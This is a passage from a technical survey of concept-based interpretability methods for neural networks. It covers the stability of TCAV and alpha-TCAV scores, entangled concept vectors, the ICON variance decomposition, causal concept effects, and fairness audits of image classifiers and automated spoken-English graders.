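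The scores became much more stable in all four cases with the difference of means, but levelled off early in three of the four with support vector machines. Part of the reason must be that the support vector machine's vector was still changing, which would flip signs even for inputs not especially close to zero.

Wenkmann and Garreau trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and used the records of women as positive examples of the concept "female". When they used support vector machines at the first hidden layer and 10 random records, the fitted standard deviation of the score was 0.45. The largest possible value is 0.5, which occurs when half the runs score 0 and half score 1, so individual runs must often have given opposite answers about whether "female" raises or lowers the prediction. With 300 random records, the standard deviation was still 0.24.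 An auditor who ran the test once to look for sex discrimination could report a strong effect or none, depending on which random records they used.

Averaging the scores of several runs reduces the variation, because the average of *s* independent scores has 1/*s* of the variance of one score. When Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random photographs among different numbers of runs, the average score became more stable as the number of runs rose, even though each run used fewer photographs. Doubling the number of runs multiplied the computing time by about 1.5.

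### Replacing votes with degrees

TCAV in effect lets each photograph vote. A positive sensitivity counts as 1 and any other as 0, so a tiny change near zero flips a whole vote. *α*-TCAV, which Schnoor and colleagues proposed in 2026, gives partial votes instead. Each photograph contributes

Φ(*κS*/*τ*),

where *S* is its concept sensitivity, *τ* is the standard deviation of *S* across new draws of the examples, and Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The number *κ* sets how sharply the vote changes near zero. The class's score is the average of these contributions.

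When *κ* = 1, a photograph whose sensitivity is twice the noise contributes 0.98, and one whose sensitivity is a tenth of the noise contributes 0.54. Ordinary TCAV counts both as 1. As *κ* grows, *α*-TCAV approaches ordinary TCAV.

Estimating *τ* doesn't require training hundreds of vectors. When the concept vector is the difference of means, *S* is the average of *g* · *a* over the positive examples minus its average over the negative ones, where *a* is an example's activation. The square of *τ* is the variance of *g* · *a* among the positives divided by their number, plus the same quantity for the negatives. So *S*/*τ* is the statistic from Welch's t-test, computed separately for each photograph.

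Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of *κ*, one of which is the calibrated setting, *κ* = 1. With this setting, the photograph's contribution is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming all values of that sensitivity were equally plausible beforehand. This is easier to interpret than an ordinary TCAV score, but it describes a direction in activation space and is not the probability that the network relies on stripes.

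Setting *κ* = 1/√(*s* − 1) gives, on average, the same score as splitting the examples into *s* batches, training a vector on each and averaging the TCAV scores. For five batches, *κ* is one half, so the two photographs above contribute 0.84 and 0.52.

### The neutral case

We can compare all four scores for one photograph whose true sensitivity is zero. Schnoor and colleagues assume that the measured sensitivity is normally distributed, so *S*/*τ* is a standard normal variable *Z*.

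With one vector, the vote is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging five independent votes reduces the variance to 0.25/5 = 0.05.

The smooth scores take a little more work. The mean of Φ(*κZ*) is one half, so its variance is the average of Φ(*κZ*)² minus 0.25. Since Φ(*κZ*) is the probability that another standard normal variable is below *κZ*, its square is the probability that two such variables, *A* and *B*, are both below it. In other words, *A* − *κZ* and *B* − *κZ* are both negative. These two differences share the term *κZ*, which gives them a correlation of *ρ* = *κ*²/(1 + *κ*²). Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation *ρ* are both negative with probability 1/4 + arcsin(*ρ*)/2π, so the variance is

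arcsin(*ρ*)/2π.

For the matching setting with five batches, *ρ* is 1/5 and the variance is about 0.032. For the calibrated setting, *ρ* is 1/2 and the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The last two columns of the table apply the same model to a photograph whose true sensitivity is positive and twice as large as the noise of a vector trained on all the examples. Its ideal score is 1.

| Score | Variance, neutral photograph | Mean, sensitive photograph | Variance, sensitive photograph |
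|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, ordinary vote | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| Mean of five runs, each with a fifth of the examples | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.030 |
| Smooth vote, matching setting | 0.032 | 0.81 | 0.015 |
| Smooth vote, calibrated setting | 0.083 | 0.92 | 0.017 |

The matching score for the neutral photograph has about a third less variance than the mean of five runs. The calibrated score varies more than either because it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

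The variances in the neutral column don't depend on the number of examples, because a larger sample shrinks *S* for a neutral photograph and *τ* by the same factor. Smoothing therefore reduces the coin-flip problem without removing it. Lowering the variance further requires a smaller *κ*, which also pulls the scores of sensitive photographs towards one half.

Splitting the examples has the same drawback. Each of the five vectors is noisier than a single vector trained on all the examples, so the sensitive photograph's average score drops from 0.98 to 0.81. In this case even the variance rises, from 0.022 to 0.030.

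### One vector or several

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing a fixed number of random examples among several modest-sized runs and averaging the scores. They recommend a single large sample, with the difference of means, only when someone needs the vector itself, for example to steer a model. Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend training one vector on all the data in both cases and computing a smooth score from it.

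Wenkmann and Garreau's advice assumes that a single run's score would stay about as variable with more random examples. This is true for neutral inputs and was often true for their support vector machines, but their difference-of-means scores varied much less with 300 examples than with 10. They also aim for a reproducible score, so they don't consider it a drawback if splitting moves the score towards one half.

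Schnoor and colleagues prove that, if the noise is normally distributed and *τ* is estimated well, the matching score for a whole class has the same average as the multi-run score and no larger variance. The proof uses the true variability of the vector, so the result may not hold exactly when that variability is estimated from a few dozen examples.

They also split the examples differently, giving each run its own share of the positive examples as well as the random ones. Wenkmann and Garreau split only the random examples and use all the positives in every run, as Kim and colleagues do. Using all the positives keeps each vector more precise, so the score should move less towards one half. But the runs then all share whatever is unusual about the positive examples, and averaging the runs can't remove that.

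If random examples are practically free, there is no need to split a fixed supply, since every run can have a large sample of its own. The positive examples are then the limit. For the difference of means, the vector's total variance when someone redraws both sets is

*V*₊/*n*₊ + *V*₋/*n*₋,

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples and *V*₊ and *V*₋ are the total variances of a single example's activation in each set. Suppose both variances equal *V*. With 50 examples of each kind, the vector's variance is 0.04*V*. Raising the number of random examples to 500 reduces it to 0.022*V*, and no number of random examples can bring it below 0.02*V*. Doubling the positives to 100 as well gives 0.012*V*. Wenkmann and Garreau also found that extra concept examples generally made the vectors and sensitivities more stable, though the effect on TCAV scores was less regular.

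### A test on photographs of birds

Schnoor and colleagues tested the four scores on bird photographs with labelled attributes. They kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed, trained a small classifier on top of it, and studied ten attributes in ten species. They computed each vector as a difference of means, using 40, 160 or 400 examples, and redrew the examples 250 times. The multi-run score used five batches.

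For all four methods, including ordinary TCAV, the variance of the class scores fell as the number of examples grew. The matching score varied least and ordinary TCAV varied most. The matching score's average stayed close to the multi-run score's average, as the theory predicts.

The accuracy check used reference vectors computed from a separate, larger set of examples. It measured how well each photograph's score predicted the sign of its sensitivity along the reference vector. One reference vector came from comparing all the examples that had an attribute with all those that didn't, regardless of species, so it may partly represent the species that have the attribute. The other came from comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averaging the results.

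The calibrated score predicted the pooled reference best. The matching score was generally more reliable for predicting the reference balanced by species, probably because it is more conservative and so has a smaller error when the vector points in a somewhat wrong direction. The error relative to the balanced reference rose slightly with more examples for some of the smooth scores, as the random noise shrank and the systematic difference between the two directions became more visible.

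Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts. The matching score ranked them almost exactly as the multi-run score did, and the calibrated score ranked them almost exactly as ordinary TCAV did. Smoothing therefore helps little if someone only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most. It is more useful when a decision depends on a score near one half, because it shows that the evidence is weak instead of giving a different answer in each run.

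For most audits, it is reasonable to compute the difference of means from all the available positive examples and a much larger random sample, and to report the calibrated score. Repeating the calculation with different halves of the positive examples then shows how much the score depends on which photographs of stripes someone collected. Using 500 new random sets can't show this. No standard number of examples works everywhere. Wenkmann and Garreau found that variability depended on the layer, the scaling of the activations and the settings of the classifier, and they advise checking the numbers again for each new network.

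## Whether a high score shows that the network uses the concept

A TCAV score can be the same in every run and still be wrong about whether the network uses the concept. To find out how often this happens, researchers need networks for which they already know whether the concept is used. They usually train these networks on data they have built themselves, so that they control which features could help with the task.

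### Captions that may or may not be right

Kim and colleagues built such a test from photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, each with a caption at the bottom. They trained four networks, each with a different share of random captions. For one network, every caption named the object. For the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in a fixed share of the pictures, up to all of them. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both.

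They then tested each network on photographs without captions. High accuracy meant that the network could recognise the object, while a drop meant that it had depended on the caption. They computed TCAV scores for two concepts, "image" and "caption". The examples of "caption" were captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

The scores matched the accuracies. The networks classified taxis well without captions, regardless of what share of the captions had been random, and "image" had a high score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the score for "image".

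This is good evidence that TCAV can work, but the test was easy. Shuffling the pixels removed the cucumbers from the caption examples, so the two concepts could hardly be confused. People can rarely separate real concepts so cleanly. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the known answer is only approximate. A network might use the caption whenever there is one and recognise the object only when there isn't, and it would still do well on images without captions.

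Kim and colleagues also used these networks to test saliency maps. They recruited 50 people online and showed each person maps from one network, trained with either perfectly reliable or completely random captions. In each of six tasks, participants saw four photographs with their maps and rated, out of 10, how important the image and the caption were to the network. They gave the higher rating to the one that mattered more to the network 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. The study used two kinds of map, and whenever one kind led people to the right answer, the other did not.

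The caption was always at the bottom, which should have suited saliency maps because they show location. That makes the result more damaging to them. But nobody in the study saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show that people understand a network better with TCAV. People can read a score easily, but it is harder to determine whether the score is right.

### One vector, two concepts

Nicolson and colleagues studied concepts that occur together, using three versions of their artificial Elements pictures. In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. In another, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. They trained a network on each version and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle".

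The similarity showed no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, it was almost as high as the similarity between two vectors for "red". The paper defines the vector for "red" as entangled with "triangle" if its dot product with the activations is larger for pictures with triangles than for pictures without them.

Entanglement changed the scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores at several layers of the first network. In the second network, "red" also had a high score. Yet this network could recognise the class without red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 pictures with striped triangles among the 5,000 test pictures.

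Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how triangular the objects are and one for how red they are, and the class logit depends only on the first. The gradient is then (1, 0). A pure "red" vector, (0, 1), gives a concept sensitivity of zero. But if all the examples of red are triangles, the difference of means points along (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the triangle direction. Every picture then has a positive sensitivity, so "red" scores 1.0 even though the logit doesn't depend on redness.

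A similarity of 0.1 has the same result, because the sensitivities, though much smaller, are still positive. A concept that the network ignores can therefore get the highest possible score because it overlaps slightly with one that the network uses. This would explain why the second network had a high score for "red" even though its similarity was small.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for "red" was misleading. They are probably right, but perfect accuracy shows only that the network did not need red, and red could still have affected the logit. In that version of the data, every red object was a triangle, so red was useful evidence, and the network may have learned to raise the logit slightly when it detected red. Comparing the logits for the same striped triangles drawn in red and in blue would show whether it did.

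Entanglement can come from the examples or from the network. If all the red examples are triangles, adding red squares and circles will help. But a network trained without red squares may represent "red" and "triangle" in overlapping ways, and better examples may not separate them. Concepts that exclude each other become entangled too. Nicolson and colleagues often found negative similarities between colours, so their vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

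The problem also affects photographs. Rane and colleagues describe an experiment on celebrity portraits by Erogullari and colleagues. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction, because beards and neckties both appear almost exclusively on men. Moving an image generator's activations along the "necktie" vector also added moustaches. Erogullari and colleagues proposed adjusting the vectors after training so that they are at right angles to each other.

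### Dividing a layer's variance among the concepts

Rane and colleagues blame such errors on testing one concept at a time, as both TCAV and linear probes do. Their ICON decomposition, published in August 2026, examines all the concepts together. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains beyond what stronger concepts explain.

ICON needs an auditing dataset in which every input has a label for every concept. It treats the correct answer, called the outcome, as one more concept. ICON first rescales each entry of the activations and each label to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

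The first step uses partial least squares, a statistical method for relating two large sets of variables. Let *H* be the table of activations and *C* the table of labels, each with one row per input. The method looks for a direction *u* in activation space and a set of weights *v* on the concepts, both of length 1, that make the covariance

Cov(*Hu*, *Cv*)

as large as possible. *Cv* is a blend of concepts, for example mostly "male" with some "high income", and *Hu* is how far each input's activation lies along the matching direction. ICON then subtracts from the activations everything that *Hu* explains, subtracts from the labels everything that *Cv* explains, and searches what is left for the next pair. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1 percent of the total squared covariance. Because the values *Hu* from different pairs are uncorrelated, their variances can simply be added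 up.

The second step divides the variance of each *Hu* among the original concepts. ICON adds the concepts to a regression one at a time, from the largest weight in the blend to the smallest, ignoring sign. It credits each concept only with the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. A concept's importance is its total credit over all the pairs, divided by the layer's total variance. The importances and the unexplained share add up to 100 percent.

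Suppose a direction has a correlation of 0.8 with a person's sex and no connection with income except through sex, and that the correlation between sex and income is 0.5. On its own, income has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the direction and seems to explain 0.4² = 16 percent of its variance. ICON adds sex first, which explains 64 percent of the variance, and income then gets zero because it explains nothing more.

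### How ICON did when the answer was known

Rane and colleagues first used small artificial images. The correct answer depended on one true signal and two confounders, which are features that affect both the image and the answer. Only 15 of their 100 concepts affected the images, and another 60 were merely correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks and gave every method 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

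They measured the error as the share of importance that a method assigned to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| The logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON was much better at the two internal layers, though it still misplaced a third of the importance at the earlier one. Its main advantage was in rejecting concepts that had no influence themselves but were correlated with one that did. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to these concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON assigned grew by a factor of at most 1.2. ICON's error also levelled off with only about 250 labelled images.

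The comparison is not quite fair to TCAV, because the "true" importance was the share of a layer's variance that a concept causes, which ICON is designed to estimate and TCAV is not. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in scale explains some of the error of probes and concept vectors. But four of the seven other methods were standard regression measures, most of which also divide up variance, and ICON beat those too at the internal layers.

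The next test used a skin-cancer classifier. Rane and colleagues added an artificial microscope artefact to a share of the melanoma images, ranging from 0 to 90 percent, and trained one network on each version of the data. The artefact contributed 0.2 percentage points to accuracy when it was in 10 percent of the melanoma images and 7 points when it was in 90 percent. The importance ICON assigned to the artefact at the logits rose from about zero to 43 percent of everything the listed concepts and diagnoses explained.

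They then audited the network that had never seen the artefact, using images in which the artefact and melanoma were correlated at levels from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artefact less than 1 percent in the last two layers at every level of correlation. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation, up to 12 percent, and the scores from concept vectors stayed high. A timestamp that no network had seen in training gave similar results. ICON again stayed below 1 percent, while the difference of means gave about 9 percent and ordinary TCAV varied between 0.5 and 11 percent.

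Each of these percentages is a share of a total over nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, so a method that treated all of them alike would give each 5.6 percent. A figure of 9 percent is therefore not strong evidence that the network uses an artefact. Also, one of the two layers was the logits, where a single vector's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. But converting the scores to shares doesn't fully explain the false alarms, because the other methods' original scores for these artefacts were not near zero either.

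Rane and colleagues also assume that a network can't rely on something it never saw in training. The network can't have learned the artefact as a shortcut, but the artefact can still affect its output, for instance if the network mistakes a dark edge for part of a lesion. Comparing the logits for the same image with and without the artefact would show whether this happens.

### Two audits of brain scans

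Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to two networks without anyone knowing which concepts the networks used. Both networks used brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The researchers audited both with 30 concepts, including health, income and scanner settings.

The first network classified people as binge drinking either at least weekly or never, with 60 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. ICON's results suggested that the network relied on sex, although the accuracy alone could suggest that binge drinking leaves a visible trace in the brain. The share explained by sex grew from layer to layer and was largest at the logit, where binge drinking explained almost nothing more. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked binge drinking, body mass index and past addiction highly too, so its results did not show what the network had learned.

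To check this, Rane and colleagues trained a new network on data in which men and women were equally likely to binge drink. Its accuracy was 53.3 percent, so most of the earlier network's apparent success had depended on sex. The 3.3 points above chance could come from a weak trace of drinking or from another shortcut.

The second network estimated people's ages with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77 percent of the variance in the network's predictions to actual age, and no more than 1 percent to any other concept. The probe also gave high scores to employment status, sex, reaction time and household income, several of which vary with age.

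The researchers ran two checks on the eight concepts that either method had ranked in its top five after age. In one, they selected a group of test participants in which a concept no longer varied with age, and compared the network's error on this group with its error on a matched one. The average error changed by less than 0.07 years for each of the six concepts they could test this way, and none of the changes was statistically significant. They could not test employment status, the probe's top concept, because some age groups contained no retired people.

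The other check was a conditional independence test, which tests whether the prediction is linked to a concept among people who are alike in age and in the other seven concepts. It found links for the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of drinking, which were also ICON's top three concepts. This agreement is limited evidence, because ICON also removes what age and stronger concepts explain, so the two methods test nearly the same thing. Retraining the drinking network was a tougher test, because it changed what the network could learn.

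### What ICON can miss

ICON detects only linear relations. In the earlier example of striped and plain animals at the corners of a square, the label "striped" has no covariance with either number in the activation, so ICON would give stripes no importance, although the layer encodes them perfectly. The variance due to stripes would be counted as unexplained, along with all variance due to concepts missing from the list. In the skin-cancer networks, the unexplained share was about 80 percent or more at every hidden layer.

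Giving shared variance to the strongest concept prevents false alarms but can hide a real influence. Suppose a direction equals 0.5 times sex plus 0.4 times income plus noise, where the direction, sex and income each have variance 1, and the correlation between sex and income is 0.8. The direction's correlation is then 0.82 with sex and 0.80 with income, and together they explain 73 percent of its variance. ICON adds sex first and credits it with 67 percent, which leaves 6 percent for income, although income matters almost as much. In another sample, income might have the slightly higher correlation and get about 64 percent, which would leave about 9 percent for sex. Rane and colleagues point out that there is no uniquely correct way to divide shared variance, and they chose a rule that suits screening. But an auditor should not take a low figure to mean that a concept has little influence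 if the concept is closely related to one with a high figure.

Correlation with the outcome can hide a shortcut in the same way. If the correct diagnosis almost always occurs with the shortcut in the auditing dataset, ICON may attribute variance produced by the shortcut to the diagnosis.

A concept can explain much of a layer's variance without affecting the output. For example, a layer might have 100 entries, 99 of which record the brightness of the photograph while one records whether it contains a band-aid. If the rest of the network uses only the band-aid entry, the band-aid determines every prediction, but ICON assigns it 1 percent of this layer and brightness 99 percent. The artificial images showed a less extreme version of this. Two layers before the logit, concepts that were visible in the image but irrelevant to the answer had 72 to 84 percent of the true importance, compared with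 1 or 2 percent at the logit.

For this reason, Rane and colleagues advise following a concept through the layers instead of relying on one figure. The figure at the logit comes closest to measuring use, but ICON was no better there than the best regression method. That figure also depends on how common the concept is. Only 184 of the 25,331 photographs in the skin-cancer collection contain a band-aid. Even if a band-aid shifted the logit by a full standard deviation, which could decide the diagnosis for patients wearing one, it would explain only about 0.7 percent of the logit's variance, less than the 1 percent treated as negligible in the tests above.

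### Changing the concept in the input

A more direct test is to change the concept in the input and record what happens to the prediction. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises bicycles. If bicycles and cars often appear in the same photographs, "car" may seem important for the class "bicycle". But if someone edits out the cars and the output barely changes, the network isn't using them.

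They define the causal concept effect of a concept *C* on the network's output *f* as

CaCE = E[*f* | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f* | do(*C* = 0)].

E stands for the average over images, and do(*C* = 1) means adding the concept to the image and changing nothing else. Without the "do", the formula would compare photographs that happen to contain cars with photographs that don't, and these may differ in many other ways. The definition assumes that a concept can be changed by itself, which is impossible for some concepts, such as mutually exclusive ones.

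Goyal and colleagues, including Been Kim, first measured the effect in cases where they could make the change exactly. They trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones and varied how often the bars in each class were red. They also trained networks to tell bathrooms from showers and pasted a cut-out image of an object into some of the pictures.

| Concept | Frequency in the two classes | True effect | Simple difference in output | TCAV score |
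|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

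Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the concepts' effects. Their comparison isn't quite right, since a TCAV score has a neutral value of 0.5 and doesn't measure the size of an effect. TCAV puts the networks in almost the right order within each group, but so does the simple difference in output, because the networks trained on data with the strongest correlations also learned to rely on them most.

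Another network was trained on images in which 90 percent of the horizontal bars and 10 percent of the vertical ones were red, but it had enough data to learn to ignore colour. The true effect of colour was zero, yet the TCAV score was 1.0, so here the score reflected the correlation in the training data rather than the network's use of colour.

The difference of means shows how this could happen. If the examples come from this collection, 90 percent of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 10 percent of the green ones, so subtracting the averages leaves 0.8 of the difference between horizontal and vertical in the vector for "red". With 60 and 40 percent, 0.2 is left, which may still be enough to make most sensitivities positive. Using equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars in both sets would cancel this difference. Alternatively, colour may have had an effect on the logits too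 small to change a prediction, which can also produce a score of 1.0. In either case, it would be wrong to take the score as a sign that the network relies on colour.

Most concepts are harder to change than the colour of a bar, so Goyal and colleagues train an image generator that takes a concept label as an input. They generate the same image with the label on and off and compare the network's outputs. When they generated both images from scratch, the estimates were close to the true effects in the table, for example 0.59 for a true effect of 0.58. When they started from a real image and generated only its counterpart, the estimates were often too low, in one case 0.04 for a true effect of 0.39.

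The generator can also learn the correlations that the test is meant to avoid, for example by adding cars whenever it draws bicycles. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the estimated effect is large when the concept is the class itself and close to zero when the concept is a meaningless label assigned at random. A generator that fails either check is unreliable, and passing both doesn't guarantee correct estimates.

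### Edited restaurant reviews

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had people make the changes instead in *CEBaB*. They asked paid workers to alter one aspect of each of 2,299 restaurant reviews, such as the food or the noise, and leave the rest unchanged. "Excellent lobster, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, but rude waiter". This produced 15,089 texts in all. Five people checked every text, and the majority agreed with the intended change in 99 percent of cases.

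The researchers then trained language models to predict a review's star rating. When a review's description of the food changed from bad to good, the rating predicted by one model, BERT, rose by 1.90 stars on average. The same change for noise raised it by 0.75 stars. TCAV doesn't give effects in units that are this easy to understand.

They also tested whether explanation methods could predict how much each edit would change the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings. The error in direction is 0 if the predicted changes have the right pattern, 1 if they are unrelated to the real ones, and 2 if they are exactly opposite. The error in size compares only how large the changes are. The table gives the results for BERT.

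| Method | How it predicts the effect | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the concept from the activation | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Substitute review | Finds a real review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the output from all the aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Simple difference | Compares average outputs with and without the concept | 0.72 | 0.62 |
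| CausaLM | Retrains the model to lack the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV, adapted | Uses the concept sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random guess | – | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ConceptSHAP | Averages a concept's contribution over sets of concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 |

TCAV did no better than guessing on direction and worse than guessing on size. Its error in direction was also between 0.99 and 1.02 for the three other models and for simpler versions of the task. It did better on size when the models only had to tell good reviews from bad ones. Finding a substitute review, which the researchers meant as a simple baseline, beat most of the published methods.

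The test used TCAV for something it wasn't designed to do, so this failure is less decisive than it looks. Ordinary TCAV scores describe a whole class, so Abraham and colleagues used the sensitivities for single reviews, rescaled to resemble changes in probability. They also trained the "food" vector to separate reviews that mention food from reviews that don't, so it points towards any mention of food, favourable or not. Removing praise of the food lowered BERT's rating by 0.82 stars, while removing a complaint about it raised the rating by 1.00, so no single estimate for "food" could have been right for both.

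TCAV also received no information about which way the edit went. If a method makes the same prediction for two opposite changes, its errors in direction average exactly 1, so a result near 1.00 was almost inevitable. Using separate vectors for "good food" and "bad food" would have made the test fairer. The experiment does show that a concept sensitivity can't replace an actual edit when someone wants to know what would change a particular prediction.

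One weakness of edits is that they vary from person to person. Two people asked to make the food in a review sound worse will write different sentences. Abraham and colleagues had 176 cases in which the same review was edited twice with the same goal, and the two edits' star ratings usually differed by at most one. Editing also costs money and works only for concepts that someone can change in the input. It is easy to recolour a bar, but hard to give a brain scan the features of a different sex. When a concept is hard to edit, retraining on balanced data, as in the study of binge drinking, may be the best available test.

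### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which concept to test, but an auditor often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, again including Kim, studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted artefacts in image collections, trained networks that verifiably relied on those artefacts, and examined whether explanations would reveal the problem to someone who didn't know what the artefact was. They tested saliency-type methods, concept activation vectors and methods that rank the training examples by their influence.

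All of them were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The saliency-type methods could also indicate a shortcut in networks that weren't using it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, though these may not include concept vectors. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

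TCAV can't reveal an unsuspected shortcut such as background blur, because people wouldn't collect photographs with blurred backgrounds unless they already suspected that blur matters. Anyone who does suspect it can simply blur the backgrounds of ordinary photographs and see whether the predictions change. ACE may find shortcuts that are easier to see without anyone suspecting them first, but blur is harder to find this way, since a person looking at a group of blurred patches may see only grass or sky.

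A large unexplained share in ICON is weak evidence of a hidden shortcut, although it is meant to indicate that something is missing from the list of concepts. At the logits, the unexplained share was about 55 percent for the skin-cancer network trained without the planted shortcut (an artificial artefact), compared with 42 percent for a network that had learned to use it. The second figure was lower partly because the artefact was on the list.

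## Fairness: testing for sensitivity to gender, race and other attributes

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which a decision should not depend. Removing it from the data doesn't guarantee that a network ignores it. An image classifier has no input field for gender and may have no class called "woman", but gender is often visible in photographs, and the network can learn to use it to predict other things. An auditor can't switch a field from "male" to "female" and run the network again, but can build a concept vector for "female" from examples alone and test whether moving the network's activations in that direction raises the logit for "nurse".

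### Aprons and ping-pong balls

Kim and colleagues ran this test on GoogLeNet and Inception v3, two image classifiers from the mid-2010s, using concept images from labelled collections and a search engine. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". For "ping-pong ball", they compared four racial categories (Latino, East Asian, African and Caucasian) and confirmed a link that Stock and Cissé had reported in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017). In that earlier study, a classifier very often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball".

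These relative scores compare the groups with one another. The signal for race grew stronger towards the output, while "striped" already influenced "zebra" in earlier layers. Scores tend to become more extreme near the output anyway, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that race influenced the prediction more directly.

Stock and Cissé had more direct evidence for another class, "basketball". Black and white people appeared in almost equal shares of its training pictures, 53 and 55 percent. Yet among the pictures that were hardest to push into another class, 78 percent showed a black person and 44 percent a white person. Among the easiest to push, the figures were about 20 and 90 percent. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* also describes pairs of similar photographs that differed mainly in skin colour. The network labelled every picture of a black person "basketball" and gave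 the others different labels. One possible reason is that black people were rarer in the other classes. If so, balancing a single class would not prevent the problem.

### A spoken English test marked by software

Automatic graders now mark spoken English tests that people take for immigration and jobs. A grader should respond to fluency and grammar, but not to the speaker's age, sex or first language. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) audits two graders. One is based on the language model BERT and receives only a transcript. The other is based on the speech recogniser Whisper and receives both the recording and the transcript.

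The recordings came from a business English test in which candidates answer six short questions about themselves and human examiners mark them from 0 to 6. Both graders came within one point of the examiners about 80 percent of the time. Labroo and colleagues defined each concept by sorting the 1,657 training speakers by sex, age or first language, so the negative examples for "Dutch" were all the speakers with other first languages. As a control, they also built vectors for proficiency, which a grader must respond to.

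A grader outputs one mark, so there is no class whose inputs TCAV could count. The audit instead measures the angle between the concept vector *v* and the gradient *g* of each speaker's mark:

*B* = average over speakers of [1 − cos(*v*, *g*)].

A value of 1 means that the gradient and the concept vector are at right angles and the mark doesn't respond to the concept. More of the concept raises the mark when the value is below 1 and lowers it when the value is above 1. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so *B* doesn't measure how many points an attribute adds or removes.

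| Concept | Examiners' average mark, compared with other speakers | BERT, first layer | BERT, second layer | Whisper, first layer | Whisper, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A2 or above | +2.51 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Level B2 or above | +1.77 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Female | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Aged 30 or under | −0.17 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
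| Dutch | +0.82 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Gujarati | −0.45 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Labroo and colleagues conclude that a grader can encode an attribute without using it. At Whisper's first layer, a linear classifier recognised a speaker's sex with 85 percent accuracy, yet Whisper's *B* stayed close to 1. In BERT, the classifier's accuracy was at most 57 percent. They attribute BERT's response to "Dutch" to the data, because examiners also gave Dutch speakers higher marks. The only effect they could not explain by a difference in marks was a slight sensitivity against women at BERT's second layer.

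That last effect is weak evidence of bias because the classifier behind the vector was right only 51.8 percent of the time and the layer has only 20 entries. The cosine of two random directions in a space with *d* dimensions is typically about 1/√*d* from zero, or 0.22 for 20 dimensions. The value for women, 1.11, differs from 1 by 0.11, half that amount.

The same arithmetic matters for the finding that BERT becomes more sensitive with depth. For "Dutch", *B* differs from 1 by 0.09 in the first layer, which has 600 entries, and by 0.48 in the second. Both differences are about twice what random directions would typically give. This comparison is rough because real activations don't spread evenly in all directions. Random groups of speakers would provide a better baseline.

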